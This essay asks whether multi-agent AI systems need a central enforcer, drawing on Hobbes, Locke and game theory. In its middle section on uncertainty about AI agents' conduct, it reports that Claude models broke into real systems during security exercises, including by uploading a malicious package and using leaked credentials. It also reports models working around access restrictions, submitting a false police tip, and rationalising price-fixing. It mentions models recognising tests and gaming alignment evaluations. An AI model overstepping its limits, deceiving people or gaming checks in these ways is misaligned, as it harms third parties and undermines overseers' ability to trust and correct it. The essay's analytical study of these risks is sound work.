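# Do Multi-Agent Systems Need Centralised Enforcement When Agents Cannot Be Guaranteed to Behave Well?

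## What does it mean to enforce rules among autonomous agents?

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect what the others can achieve. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. In recent work on artificial intelligence, agents are usually language models that use software tools. Enforcement is whatever keeps agents following the system's rules when they would gain by breaking them. An old argument in political philosophy, best known from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), is that agents who cannot rely on one another to behave well need a common authority with the power to punish. Others would leave policing to the agents themselves, or design systems in which forbidden acts have no effect. The dispute has become practical because companies now let programs trade with and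 hire one another with little human supervision.

A hospital group might use a program to buy surgical gloves from a manufacturer's selling program, on a platform run by a third company. The two programs are agents, and the hospital group and the manufacturer are their principals, the parties they act for. The buying agent pays for 10,000 pairs, and the selling agent promises to ship them within three days. The platform is an open multi-agent system, which means that different parties build and run the agents that join it, and none of them can look inside another's. *Regulated MAS*, a 2013 chapter on such systems by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, lists what makes these agents hard to govern. The system cannot control how they make decisions, they may be malicious or incompetent, they come and go at will, and they serve principals whose goals can conflict.

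The agents on the glove platform have conflicting goals, unlike a team of agents that one company assembles to write code, in which a planner, an executor and a reviewer have separate jobs but a single aim. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) base this distinction on independence. They consider an agent to have its own objective if it can pursue that objective even against the other agents or the platform.

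Markets of this sort already exist. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a platform in June 2026 where agents from different builders hire one another and each builds a reputation under one persistent identity. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes smaller sites from early 2026, among them ClawGig and Clawlancer. These sites are easy to join, verification is limited and reputation systems are young, so clients can hardly tell whether an agent is reliable before it has a work history. In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees for one week, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Colleagues have little reason to cheat one another, and Anthropic says it did not make the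 market especially adversarial. It also says that legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent is able to break it. One example is the rule that a seller must ship within three days of payment. Noriega and colleagues point out that a constraint no agent could violate would look more like a law of physics than a norm.

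A sanction is a consequence that follows an agent's conduct under a norm. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016), count rewards as well as penalties, as long as they aim at compliance. They note that computing research mostly uses the word for penalties. That narrower sense is the one that matters for deterrence. If the gloves never arrive, the company behind the platform might fine the seller or suspend its account, and the buyer might take its orders elsewhere and warn others. Of these sanctions, only the fine and the suspension need anyone in charge. The manufacturer pays any fine on its selling agent, much as a business owner answers for a tax filing that an accountant prepared.

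### A social dilemma among five agents

In the glove case one party cheats another, but many norms protect something that all the agents share. Suppose five sellers on the platform hold 10 tokens each and can pay them into a fund that screens listings for fraud. Each token paid in saves the group two tokens in losses, and the savings are split equally among all five sellers, regardless of who contributed.

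If all five agents contribute everything, the fund doubles their 50 tokens to 100 and each agent ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps its 10. If one agent holds back while the other four contribute, the fund doubles 40 tokens to 80 and each agent receives 16. The free-rider also keeps its own 10, so it ends with 26, which is 6 more than if it had contributed. The other four each end with 4 fewer than if it had.

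Whatever the others do, an agent is 6 tokens better off keeping its 10 than paying them in, because its payment returns only a fifth of 20, which is 4. Each agent therefore does best by paying nothing, but if all five follow that reasoning, they finish with 10 each when they could have had 20. A situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if none cooperates, is called a social dilemma. Economists call the version with a common fund a public goods game.

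Trade can pose the same problem. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, built a market of 18 language-model agents, each of which can make one of three goods but benefits only from consuming the other two. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it, so an agent that makes two units and swaps them for one of each good it needs nets 4 in a round. But at every swap, the agent that receives an offer can take the goods and give nothing in return.

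### How large a penalty has to be

A fine changes this arithmetic if it is large enough and likely enough. Let g be the gain from a violation, F the penalty, and q the chance that someone reports the violation, proves it and punishes it. Deterrence means making the expected cost of a violation exceed its gain, which gives the condition

q × F > g.

For the five sellers, g is 6. If three violations in ten end in a fine, q is 0.3, and the fine must exceed 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 tokens. At exactly 20, a lone free-rider expects to finish with 26 − 0.3 × 20 = 20 tokens, the same as if it had contributed.

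The chance q is the product of several chances. Suppose that half of all violations are detected, the evidence holds up in three-quarters of those cases, and the penalty reaches the violator in four-fifths of the proven cases. Then q is 0.3, and the fine has to be more than three times the gain, even though judging and collecting work fairly well. If every violation were detected, q would double to 0.6 and any fine above 10 would be enough.

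A larger fine cannot always make up for poor detection. The free-rider has only 26 tokens, so the enforcer can take at most 26 unless it can reach the principal's other assets. Once q falls below 6 ÷ 26, or about 0.23, no fine within that limit deters free-riding.

The reasoning goes back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he wrote that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, which included every advantage that motivated the offender, monetary or not. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he wrote that the profit is usually more certain than the punishment and comes sooner, so the punishment must be heavier to compensate for both. The inequality accounts for uncertainty, through q, but not for delay. Deterring an agent that cares little about the future, or that can leave the platform before anyone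 hears the case, requires a heavier or quicker penalty. An incompetent agent may not weigh the penalty against the profit at all.

Penalties can also be too high. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre warn that an excessive sanction leaves no way to prevent further violations after the first. For example, a seller certain to lose its account over one late shipment has no reason to deliver its remaining orders.

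### Making a violation impossible

Some violations need no penalty because the designer can prevent them through regimentation, which means building a system so that a forbidden action cannot take effect. Under sanctioning, the agent can perform the action but then faces the consequence. Escrow, which OKX's marketplace uses for complex jobs, regiments one part of a sale. A third party or a program holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, so the seller cannot take the money without delivering. But nothing on the platform can force the manufacturer to ship the gloves. Similarly, in an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank's software can refuse to let an account go below zero but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Grossi and colleagues use the example of a rule that readers return library books within two weeks, which no library can regiment.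 Nardin and colleagues class suspending an account for a month as a sanction rather than regimentation, since it reacts to conduct and blocks the violator only for a time. Where a designer can choose between the two methods, regimentation tends to make the system more predictable but less flexible.

### Five functions, each central or distributed

Even with escrow in place, somebody has to decide whether the gloves arrived. Enforcement includes five tasks worth separating: making the rule, detecting a violation, judging it, applying the consequence, and hearing appeals. Nardin and colleagues similarly divide the work among a Legislator, a Detector, an Evaluator, an Executor and a Controller, which records sanctions and tracks whether they had the intended effect. Their model has no stage for appeals, but appeals should be a separate task when agents' inner workings are hidden, because a first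 judgement will sometimes rest on a false report or a faulty log.

Either one body or the participants at large can carry out each function. On the glove platform the options might look like this:

| Function | Central version | Distributed version |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | The platform company writes the delivery terms | Buyer and seller agree on terms in each contract |
| Detecting a violation | The company tracks every shipment | Buyers report goods that fail to arrive |
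| Judging it | The company's dispute desk decides | Each trader forms its own view of the seller |
| Applying the consequence | The company deducts a fine or suspends the account | Traders refuse to deal with the seller |
| Hearing appeals | A review board at the company reopens the case | A panel of other traders reopens the case |

Each of the five functions can be central or distributed, which gives 32 possible arrangements, not counting mixtures within a single function. Only two of these are uniform, one fully central and the other fully distributed. Asking whether a system is "centralised or not" therefore combines several questions into one.

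Enforcement can be split between a central body and the agents it governs. Noriega and colleagues class the online marketplace eBay as centralised because the company both issues and enforces the rules, but its reputation system, which helps keep sellers honest, relies on ratings from buyers. eBay still fits the usual sense of centralised enforcement, in which one body detects, judges and applies the consequences, or has the final say over these steps. In peer enforcement, the agents themselves watch, report, punish or shun one another. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) describes some detection designs that rely on a single observer of the whole system and others in which scattered monitors pool what they see.

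Whether enforcement is central or distributed can affect the outcome as well as who does the work. Nardin and colleagues imagine three neighbours who pool their solar power because a broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for 1,000 kilowatt-hours or more, and 2 cents for smaller amounts. Mary neglects the maintenance of her panels, they fail, and the group gets the lower price. John, who has had good dealings with her, overlooks it, while Joseph, who has no such history with her, tells others that she is unreliable. The same violation has led to two verdicts, and nobody is responsible for reconciling them. A single judge would produce one verdict, though it could be the harsher or the less accurate of the two. Some designs centralise only the disputes. In a 2002 design by Daskalopulu and colleagues, each party to a contract keeps its own record of who owes what, and an arbitrator hears evidence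 only when the parties disagree.

All of these arrangements depend on knowing who did what. Noriega and colleagues treat identification as a precondition for regulation, since an enforcer that cannot trace an act to a principal has nobody to hold responsible. Requiring an account is easy, but if a new one costs almost nothing, a seller with a ruined reputation can come back under another name.

### Second-order free-riding

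When agents punish violators themselves, the cost creates a second dilemma, because each agent can benefit from the punishment while leaving its cost to others. This is called second-order free-riding. The lone free-rider among the five sellers costs each contributor 4 tokens a round. Suppose that one contributor could make it comply for the next round by spending 5 tokens on gathering proof and imposing a fine. The four contributors together would recover 16 tokens, but the one that acted would spend 5 to recover 4, so none of them acts. If enforcement cost only 3 tokens, a contributor would gain by acting alone, but each would still gain more if another did it.

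Even reporting a violation can raise the same problem. In the market that Ng and Shen built, an agent that has lost goods to a cheat can broadcast a warning, which helps every other trader but exposes the sender to retaliation. In one version, agents can also give up some of their own earnings to punish a cheat, which tests whether any of them will pay or whether all wait for someone else to do it. Much of the appeal of a central enforcer is that individual traders don't have to make this decision. A platform company, for example, can fund investigators from a fee on every trade, though traders must still be willing to join the platform and pay the fee.

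## Does uncertainty about conduct create a need for a common authority?

Each of the five sellers with 10 tokens gains by withholding them, whatever the others do. Hobbes's broader argument also covers agents that would cooperate if they could rely on the others to do the same. His argument holds even if most people are not wicked, as long as nobody can tell who is. It is therefore natural to apply it to AI agents, whose developers mostly expect them to behave well but cannot guarantee it.

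*Leviathan* appeared near the end of the English civil wars, and Hobbes set out the argument in chapters 13 to 17. In outline it runs:

1. Nobody can be sure that others will keep to the rules.
2. Under that doubt, even people who would prefer peace hold back or strike first.
3. Promises do not remove the doubt.
4. Only a common power that is able to punish can remove it.
5. People who want peace therefore need such a power.

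### From distrust to a sovereign

Hobbes starts from a rough equality of strength. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is safe through their own power alone. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they will not last long if they only defend themselves while the conquerors grow stronger, so it is reasonable for them to attack first. Hobbes calls the distrust behind such attacks "diffidence" and lists it with competition and glory as the main causes of quarrel.

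Agreement alone does not solve the problem, Hobbes argues in chapter 14, because one side usually has to act before the other, and "he that performeth first has no assurance the other will perform after". A buying agent that pays for 10,000 pairs of gloves before they ship is in this position. Hobbes thought words too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people also feared some coercive power. In chapter 15 he says that someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would make himself a prey to others. On his account, people must be willing to cooperate, but they have to act on that willingness only where it is safe.

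The remedy in chapters 16 and 17 is for everyone to hand their power to one man or one assembly, which can frighten them all into keeping their agreements. A crowd can act as one person if its members authorise a single representative to act for all of them. Small alliances give too little security because a slightly larger enemy can overwhelm them, and large groups without a common head quarrel over how to use their strength.

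Hobbes's reply to the "Foole" in chapter 15 is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The Foole thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever it benefits him. Hobbes replies that a known promise-breaker cannot expect any group to take him in for its common defence, unless its members make a mistake, and that he will perish outside it. But a group that excludes promise-breakers is punishing them without a sovereign.

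Later philosophers disagreed about the structure of the problem. David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), treated it as a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the sellers' problem. Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), divided the population into "dominators", who want power over others for its own sake, and "moderates", who want it only for safety. The moderates turn aggressive because they cannot tell who is a dominator. Kavka's version is closer to the case of AI agents, since in it a few bad agents are enough to cause conflict.

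### Can anyone guarantee how an AI agent will behave?

Suppose that each agent on a platform has a 0.1% chance of breaking a serious rule in a given month. One such agent looks safe, but among 1,000 independent agents, the chance that all of them behave is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one violator. With 10,000 agents, almost every month has a violation.

Agents that run on the same model do not fail independently. If a flaw in the model made all 1,000 fail together or not at all, the chance of any violation in a given month would drop back to 0.1%. But when a violation did occur, all 1,000 agents would commit it, and no honest agent would be left to report it.

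Testing can reduce uncertainty about an agent's conduct, but slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure, and the result holds only if the tests resemble real use.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

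Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had not tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It says that building tests representative of behaviour in deployment is an open research problem. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure can't be treated as a real-world failure rate.

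Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In both this case and Anthropic's own four incidents, somebody had asked the model to hack something, and the safeguards that ship with released models were off. Anthropic thinks the conduct in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use.

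Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes lapses of a more everyday kind. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

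Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a police website while making up and performing example tasks on random web pages, as it had been instructed to do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic had written the instructions and held the logs, whereas a trading partner on an open platform would have neither.

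Developers are unsure how much their tests miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing. Catastrophes are also far rarer than cheated customers, so even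 a fully convincing report would not have answered the glove buyer's question.

Training offers no guarantee either. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught models to game them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, cite a study in which attackers got past 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most of the defences had reported almost no successful attacks. They also cite a theoretical result that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it, a suitable prompt can still bring it out. Both findings concern adversaries who search for a prompt that works. Any trading partner on an open platform can do this, because its messages go straight into the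 other agent's input.

Even if every agent served its owner faithfully, agents would still clash where their owners' goals do, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues note. In a business evaluation that Anthropic mentions, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. Price-fixing benefits the seller an agent works for but harms buyers. Outsiders were also harmed in the four break-ins, although Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises.

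### When does doubt stop willing agents from cooperating?

Hobbes's first claim therefore holds for AI agents. His second, that doubt makes even the well-disposed hold back, depends on how much doubt there is and how much they stand to lose. Suppose the buying agent can cooperate by paying in advance, and the selling agent by setting stock aside for this buyer. Their payoffs, with the buyer's first, are:

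| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the sellers' dilemma, a free-rider gained at the others' expense. Here, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3 instead of 4, so both agents cooperate if they expect each other to. If they both expect defection, they both defect. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

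Let p be the buyer's confidence that the seller will cooperate. Cooperating earns the buyer 4p on average. Defecting earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Cooperation is better when

4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

A buyer that is 60% sure of the seller expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it defects.

Agents' doubts about one another can also be self-reinforcing. Suppose that 90% of agents have these payoffs and the other 10% always defect. If the well-disposed agents all trusted one another, a partner would cooperate 90% of the time and trust would be justified. But if each of them expects only 70% of the well-disposed agents to cooperate, it puts the chance of a partner cooperating at 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, which is below the two-thirds needed for cooperation. The well-disposed agents then all defect, even though they make up most of the population. Peter Vanderschraaf's simulations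 in *War or Peace?* (2006) showed a similar effect, in which a few dominators could draw a population of moderates into general conflict.

Promises give only weak assurance in this game. An agent that intends to defect gets 3 if its partner cooperates and 2 if its partner defects, so it would promise to cooperate, as an honest agent would. Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game of the same shape. But people trust promises and keep them more than this reasoning suggests. In an experiment that Gary Charness published in 2000, one-way messages led most pairs to cooperate. Hobbes was right that promises give no guarantee, but they can raise an agent's confidence in its partner past the threshold for cooperating.

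A small failure rate does not by itself create a need for a sovereign. If one agent in 1,000 misbehaves and the rest trust one another, a buyer can be 99.9% confident in its partner, far above the two-thirds it needs for a single purchase on these terms.

Larger losses raise the confidence an agent needs to cooperate. If a lone cooperator loses L tokens instead of getting nothing, cooperation requires p/(1 − p) > 2 + L. A loss of 97 tokens raises the required confidence to 99%, and a loss of 997 raises it to 99.9%. Having more partners also makes cooperation riskier when a shared project succeeds only if everyone cooperates, as with a database that any one agent can corrupt. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of failing, a willing agent should join if there are up to 405 others. With 1,000 others, the chance that all of them behave is 37%, which is too low.

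Penalties work well here because nobody is already tempted to defect. An expected fine of 1 for defecting lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one-third, and an expected fine above 2 makes cooperation the better choice at any level of confidence. Compensation would also work without punishing anyone. If an insurer paid 2 tokens to any cooperator whose partner defected, cooperating would be better at any confidence above zero. So Hobbes's fourth step, that only a power to punish can remove the doubt, is too strong. However, the insurer must be trustworthy, and it may need a court to recover its money.

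### Rules without a standing enforcer

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) came close to building a state of nature for AI agents. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town and the same roles, rules and starting resources. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents had to keep up their energy or die. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

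These towns had no standing enforcer, and although they had a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, a report had no effect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the towns as having no enforcement, but residents could punish one another by vote. Any agent at the town hall could propose a sanction, even the permanent removal of another agent, and it took effect with 70% approval.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Violence, theft and arson | Self-government |
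|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme, rising throughout | Moderate |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Most active, often close to deadlock |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Extreme | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | No votes cast |

Depending on the model, agents without a common power kept order, committed constant crime or died out. Hobbes's claim that people without such a power live in a state of war therefore does not hold for AI agents in general. The GPT-5-mini town does not fit his account of collapse either, because its agents died from a failure to coordinate, with hardly any violence. Fear of punishment would not have kept them alive.

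Agents in the peaceful Claude town still cheated, by making false pleas for help. Akkil and colleagues checked these pleas against the credit ledger and found 18 cases in which an agent said it had no credits left while it still held some, more than in any other town. Promises also had little effect. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two such trades could be confirmed from the records across all five towns, and no bribe went through.

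In the mixed town, two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 recorded crimes. The Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town, so the presence of other agents may restrain an agent without any enforcer. It may also make an agent behave worse. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions. Testing each model alone would not have predicted either change.

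The figures come from one run of each town, although repeated runs had the same broad outcomes. The developers also used cheaper models instead of the companies' best. More important for Hobbes's argument, none of the five towns had a working police force, so the comparison cannot show whether one would have saved the Grok town.

### The enforcer is an agent too

If no agent's conduct is certain, neither is the sovereign's. John Locke made this objection to unlimited power in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he wrote that "absolute monarchs are but men". He compared accepting such a ruler for protection to guarding against polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be devoured by lions. Locke still wanted a government, because he thought people in a state of nature lacked a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out a just sentence. But a ruler whom nobody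 can judge remains in a state of nature with his subjects, and he commands far more force than any of them.

The arithmetic supports Locke. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of stealing 10 tokens from a partner in a given month. The expected loss is 10 tokens. Suppose instead that an enforcer stops all of this theft but has a 0.1% chance of taking 10 tokens from every agent. The expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 tokens again. The enforcer may still be worth having if it lets willing agents trade. But to reduce theft, it has to be more reliable than the agents it polices or have less power to take from them. In simulations by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a central host protected the agents only while it was honest.

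Hobbes foresaw the demand for a check on the ruler and thought it incoherent. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he argues that anyone who can judge and punish the sovereign is the real sovereign, who would then need someone else to punish him, and so on without end. Immanuel Kant accepted the difficulty in his *Idea for a Universal History* (1784). He wrote that human beings need a master, but that the master is a human being who needs one too, and he thought a perfect solution impossible.

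The chain need not be endless if the people being governed can check those who govern them. For Locke, the people who obey a government may also resist it when it betrays their trust. Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), stressed that a ruler has power only while enough subjects carry out his orders. Subjects must therefore cooperate at least in supporting the same ruler, with no ruler to compel them. That may be much easier than cooperating in every trade. The owners of a marketplace similarly depend on traders who can leave, though this check is weak if there is nowhere else to trade.

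### Cooperation without a ruler

Michael Taylor challenged Hobbes's argument in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), later revised as *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). He argued that people who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation without a state by making their own cooperation conditional on that of others, if they care enough about the future. He also thought the state helps to create the need for itself, because people who rely on it lose the habit of watching and helping one another. Disorder after the police withdraw therefore does not prove that order always depended on the police.

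In *Community, Anarchy and Liberty* (1982), Taylor argued that order without a state depends on community, meaning people who share beliefs and deal with one another directly and in many parts of life. Small, stable groups are much more likely to fit that description than the agents on an open platform, which come and go and may know one another only by account name. Taylor's work therefore refutes the claim that cooperation always needs a ruler, but it gives less reason to think that an open platform can do without one.

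States are the most familiar agents with no ruler above them. Hobbes described kings as standing in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing at one another, but conceded that this caused less misery than anarchy among individuals, because kings protect their subjects' industry. States are also few and long-lived, and they cannot easily return under a new name after breaking a treaty, whereas a program with a disposable account has none of these features.

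Trade law shows how governments can judge violations centrally but leave punishment to the injured country. A World Trade Organization panel decides whether a country has broken its commitments. If that country does not comply with the ruling, the organisation can authorise the injured country to retaliate with tariffs. This arrangement is fragile because it depends on governments' continued cooperation. The United States blocked appointments to the appeals body, which in December 2019 lost the quorum it needed to hear new cases. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing. States also still go to war, so their example shows that cooperation without a ruler is possible, but it is weak evidence that such cooperation is safe.

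### Angels and devils

In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), Kavka argued that people who always did what they believed to be right would still need a government, because they would differ over facts and over which moral claims should come first, and would still have to coordinate. He was disagreeing with James Madison, who wrote in *The Federalist* (1788) that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Kant had made a point similar to Kavka's in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), arguing that however good people are, they remain insecure while each acts on their own judgement of what is right.

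Two perfectly honest agents could quarrel over the gloves. The buying agent counts the three days from when it sends the payment, and the selling agent counts from when the money clears. Neither is cheating, and threatening them with fines would not settle which reading is correct. They need a rule or a judge whose decision both accept. Kavka's argument therefore holds even if there is no doubt about how AI agents will behave, but it supports an authority that settles such questions, and the parties could name one themselves in each contract. Force is needed only if the losing side still believes it is right and refuses to comply.

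Kant also considered the opposite extreme in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they had understanding. Each devil wants laws for the others and a secret exemption for itself. A well-designed constitution sets their selfish aims against one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. This suggests that it may be possible to govern agents without knowing their motives.

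But Kant's condition that the devils have understanding matters a great deal for AI agents. His devils know what situation they are in and how they will be punished if they break the law. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that the real internet was a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that its reasoning had been biased towards that view. An agent convinced that its surroundings are simulated has little reason to fear a fine.

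### From some deterrent to a single one

Uncertainty about conduct, then, gives agents a reason to want assurance when a betrayal would be costly or a project needs many of them at once. A deterrent is one source of assurance. To reach the conclusion that there must be one central deterrent, Hobbes's argument needs four further premises:

- The agents understand penalties and change their conduct to avoid them.
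- They cannot supply adequate penalties themselves.
- Several independent enforcers would do worse than one.
- The single enforcer is more reliable than the agents it governs, or easier to keep in check.

Whether agents can penalise one another without a common authority depends on the setting. It is plausible that they cannot where strangers meet only once, new accounts are very easy to create, and an agent that punishes a cheat loses more than it recovers. This is much less plausible among a few agents that stay around and can recognise one another.

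Hobbes defended the premise about rival enforcers by arguing that divided powers destroy each other. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave a more detailed account, imagining private protection agencies whose clients fall into dispute. The agencies may fight until one wins or each keeps to its own territory, or, if they are evenly matched, they may agree to accept the rulings of a common court. In that last case, the final verdict is centralised, but the agencies still investigate and punish on their own. The same could happen on the glove platform. If two dispute desks reach opposite verdicts about one shipment, the seller is both liable and cleared, which is a good reason to have one final judge. That judge would not also have to track every shipment or collect the fines.

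## When can agents keep one another in line without an authority?

Hobbes's argument does not hold where agents can penalise one another well enough on their own. Game theorists have shown that this depends mainly on how much agents value future dealings and how much they know about one another's past behaviour.

### Retaliation between two partners

Two agents that trade with each other repeatedly need no outside information, because each remembers what the other did. Suppose each earns R = 2 tokens a round if both deal honestly and P = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns T = 3 and its victim gets nothing. In a single round, cheating earns more whatever the other agent does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) uses the repeated version to study when self-interested agents will cooperate without a central authority.

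The simplest form of retaliation is to deal honestly until the partner cheats and then to cheat it in every later round. This threat works only if the future matters enough. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a token earned in the next round. It reflects both the agent's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that stays honest earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

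An agent that cheats earns T once and P in every round after that, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. If the agents care about later rounds as much as the present one, a 50% chance of meeting again after each trade is enough for the threat of lost trade to deter cheating, as a fine would.

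Retaliation fails to deter cheating when agents have too little to lose from future trades. At δ = 0.4 the agents cheat. They also cheat if both know which trade will be their last. Neither has a reason to be honest in that trade, so neither has a reason to be honest in the one before it, and so on back to the first. An owner may also launch a program for one purchase and then delete it, in which case the program has no future trades to lose, although its owner might.

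Poor observation also weakens the threat. If a buyer tests only some shipments, catching cheating with probability q, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q) for these payoffs. The threshold rises to 2/3 if the buyer tests half the shipments and to 0.91 if it tests a tenth. Permanent retaliation can also end a partnership over an honest mistake. If each agent has a 1% chance per round of cheating by accident, this happens after about 50 rounds on average. Agents can forgive occasional lapses, but this reduces the penalty for cheating.

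This kind of deterrence may not prevent a single large betrayal. If cheating once paid 101 tokens instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 0.99. If the betrayal ruins the victim, for instance by destroying its records, nobody is left to retaliate.

### Punishment by strangers

Two agents on an open platform may never meet twice, but the threat of punishment can still deter cheating if every trader can see every trade. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) describes a rule under which a cheat's next partner punishes it. The cheat must deal honestly in that trade while the new partner cheats it, and then the punishment ends. With the payoffs above, a cheat gains 1 token now and loses 2 in the next round, so the rule deters cheating if δ is at least 1/2. This is the same threshold as for two permanent partners, and it doesn't rise with the number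 of traders. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, says more generally that group size is no obvious obstacle to cooperation as long as everyone sees everything, but he considers that assumption extreme for a large group.

At the other extreme, agents know only how their own trades went and cannot recognise the partners they meet. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) showed that they can still cooperate. Each agent deals honestly until somebody cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, so the cheating spreads until it reaches the agent that started it.

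The number of cheating agents can at most double each round, so cheating takes at least ten rounds to spread through a market of 1,000. If the first cheat could exploit honest partners for ten rounds before the whole market turned, δ would have to be about 0.93 to deter it. For a million agents and twenty rounds, δ would have to be about 0.97. The required patience rises slowly with population, but the punishment falls on everybody, and one mistake can set it off. Ellison found milder versions in which cooperation restarts after a while, but these tolerate mistakes only if mistakes are rare across the whole population.

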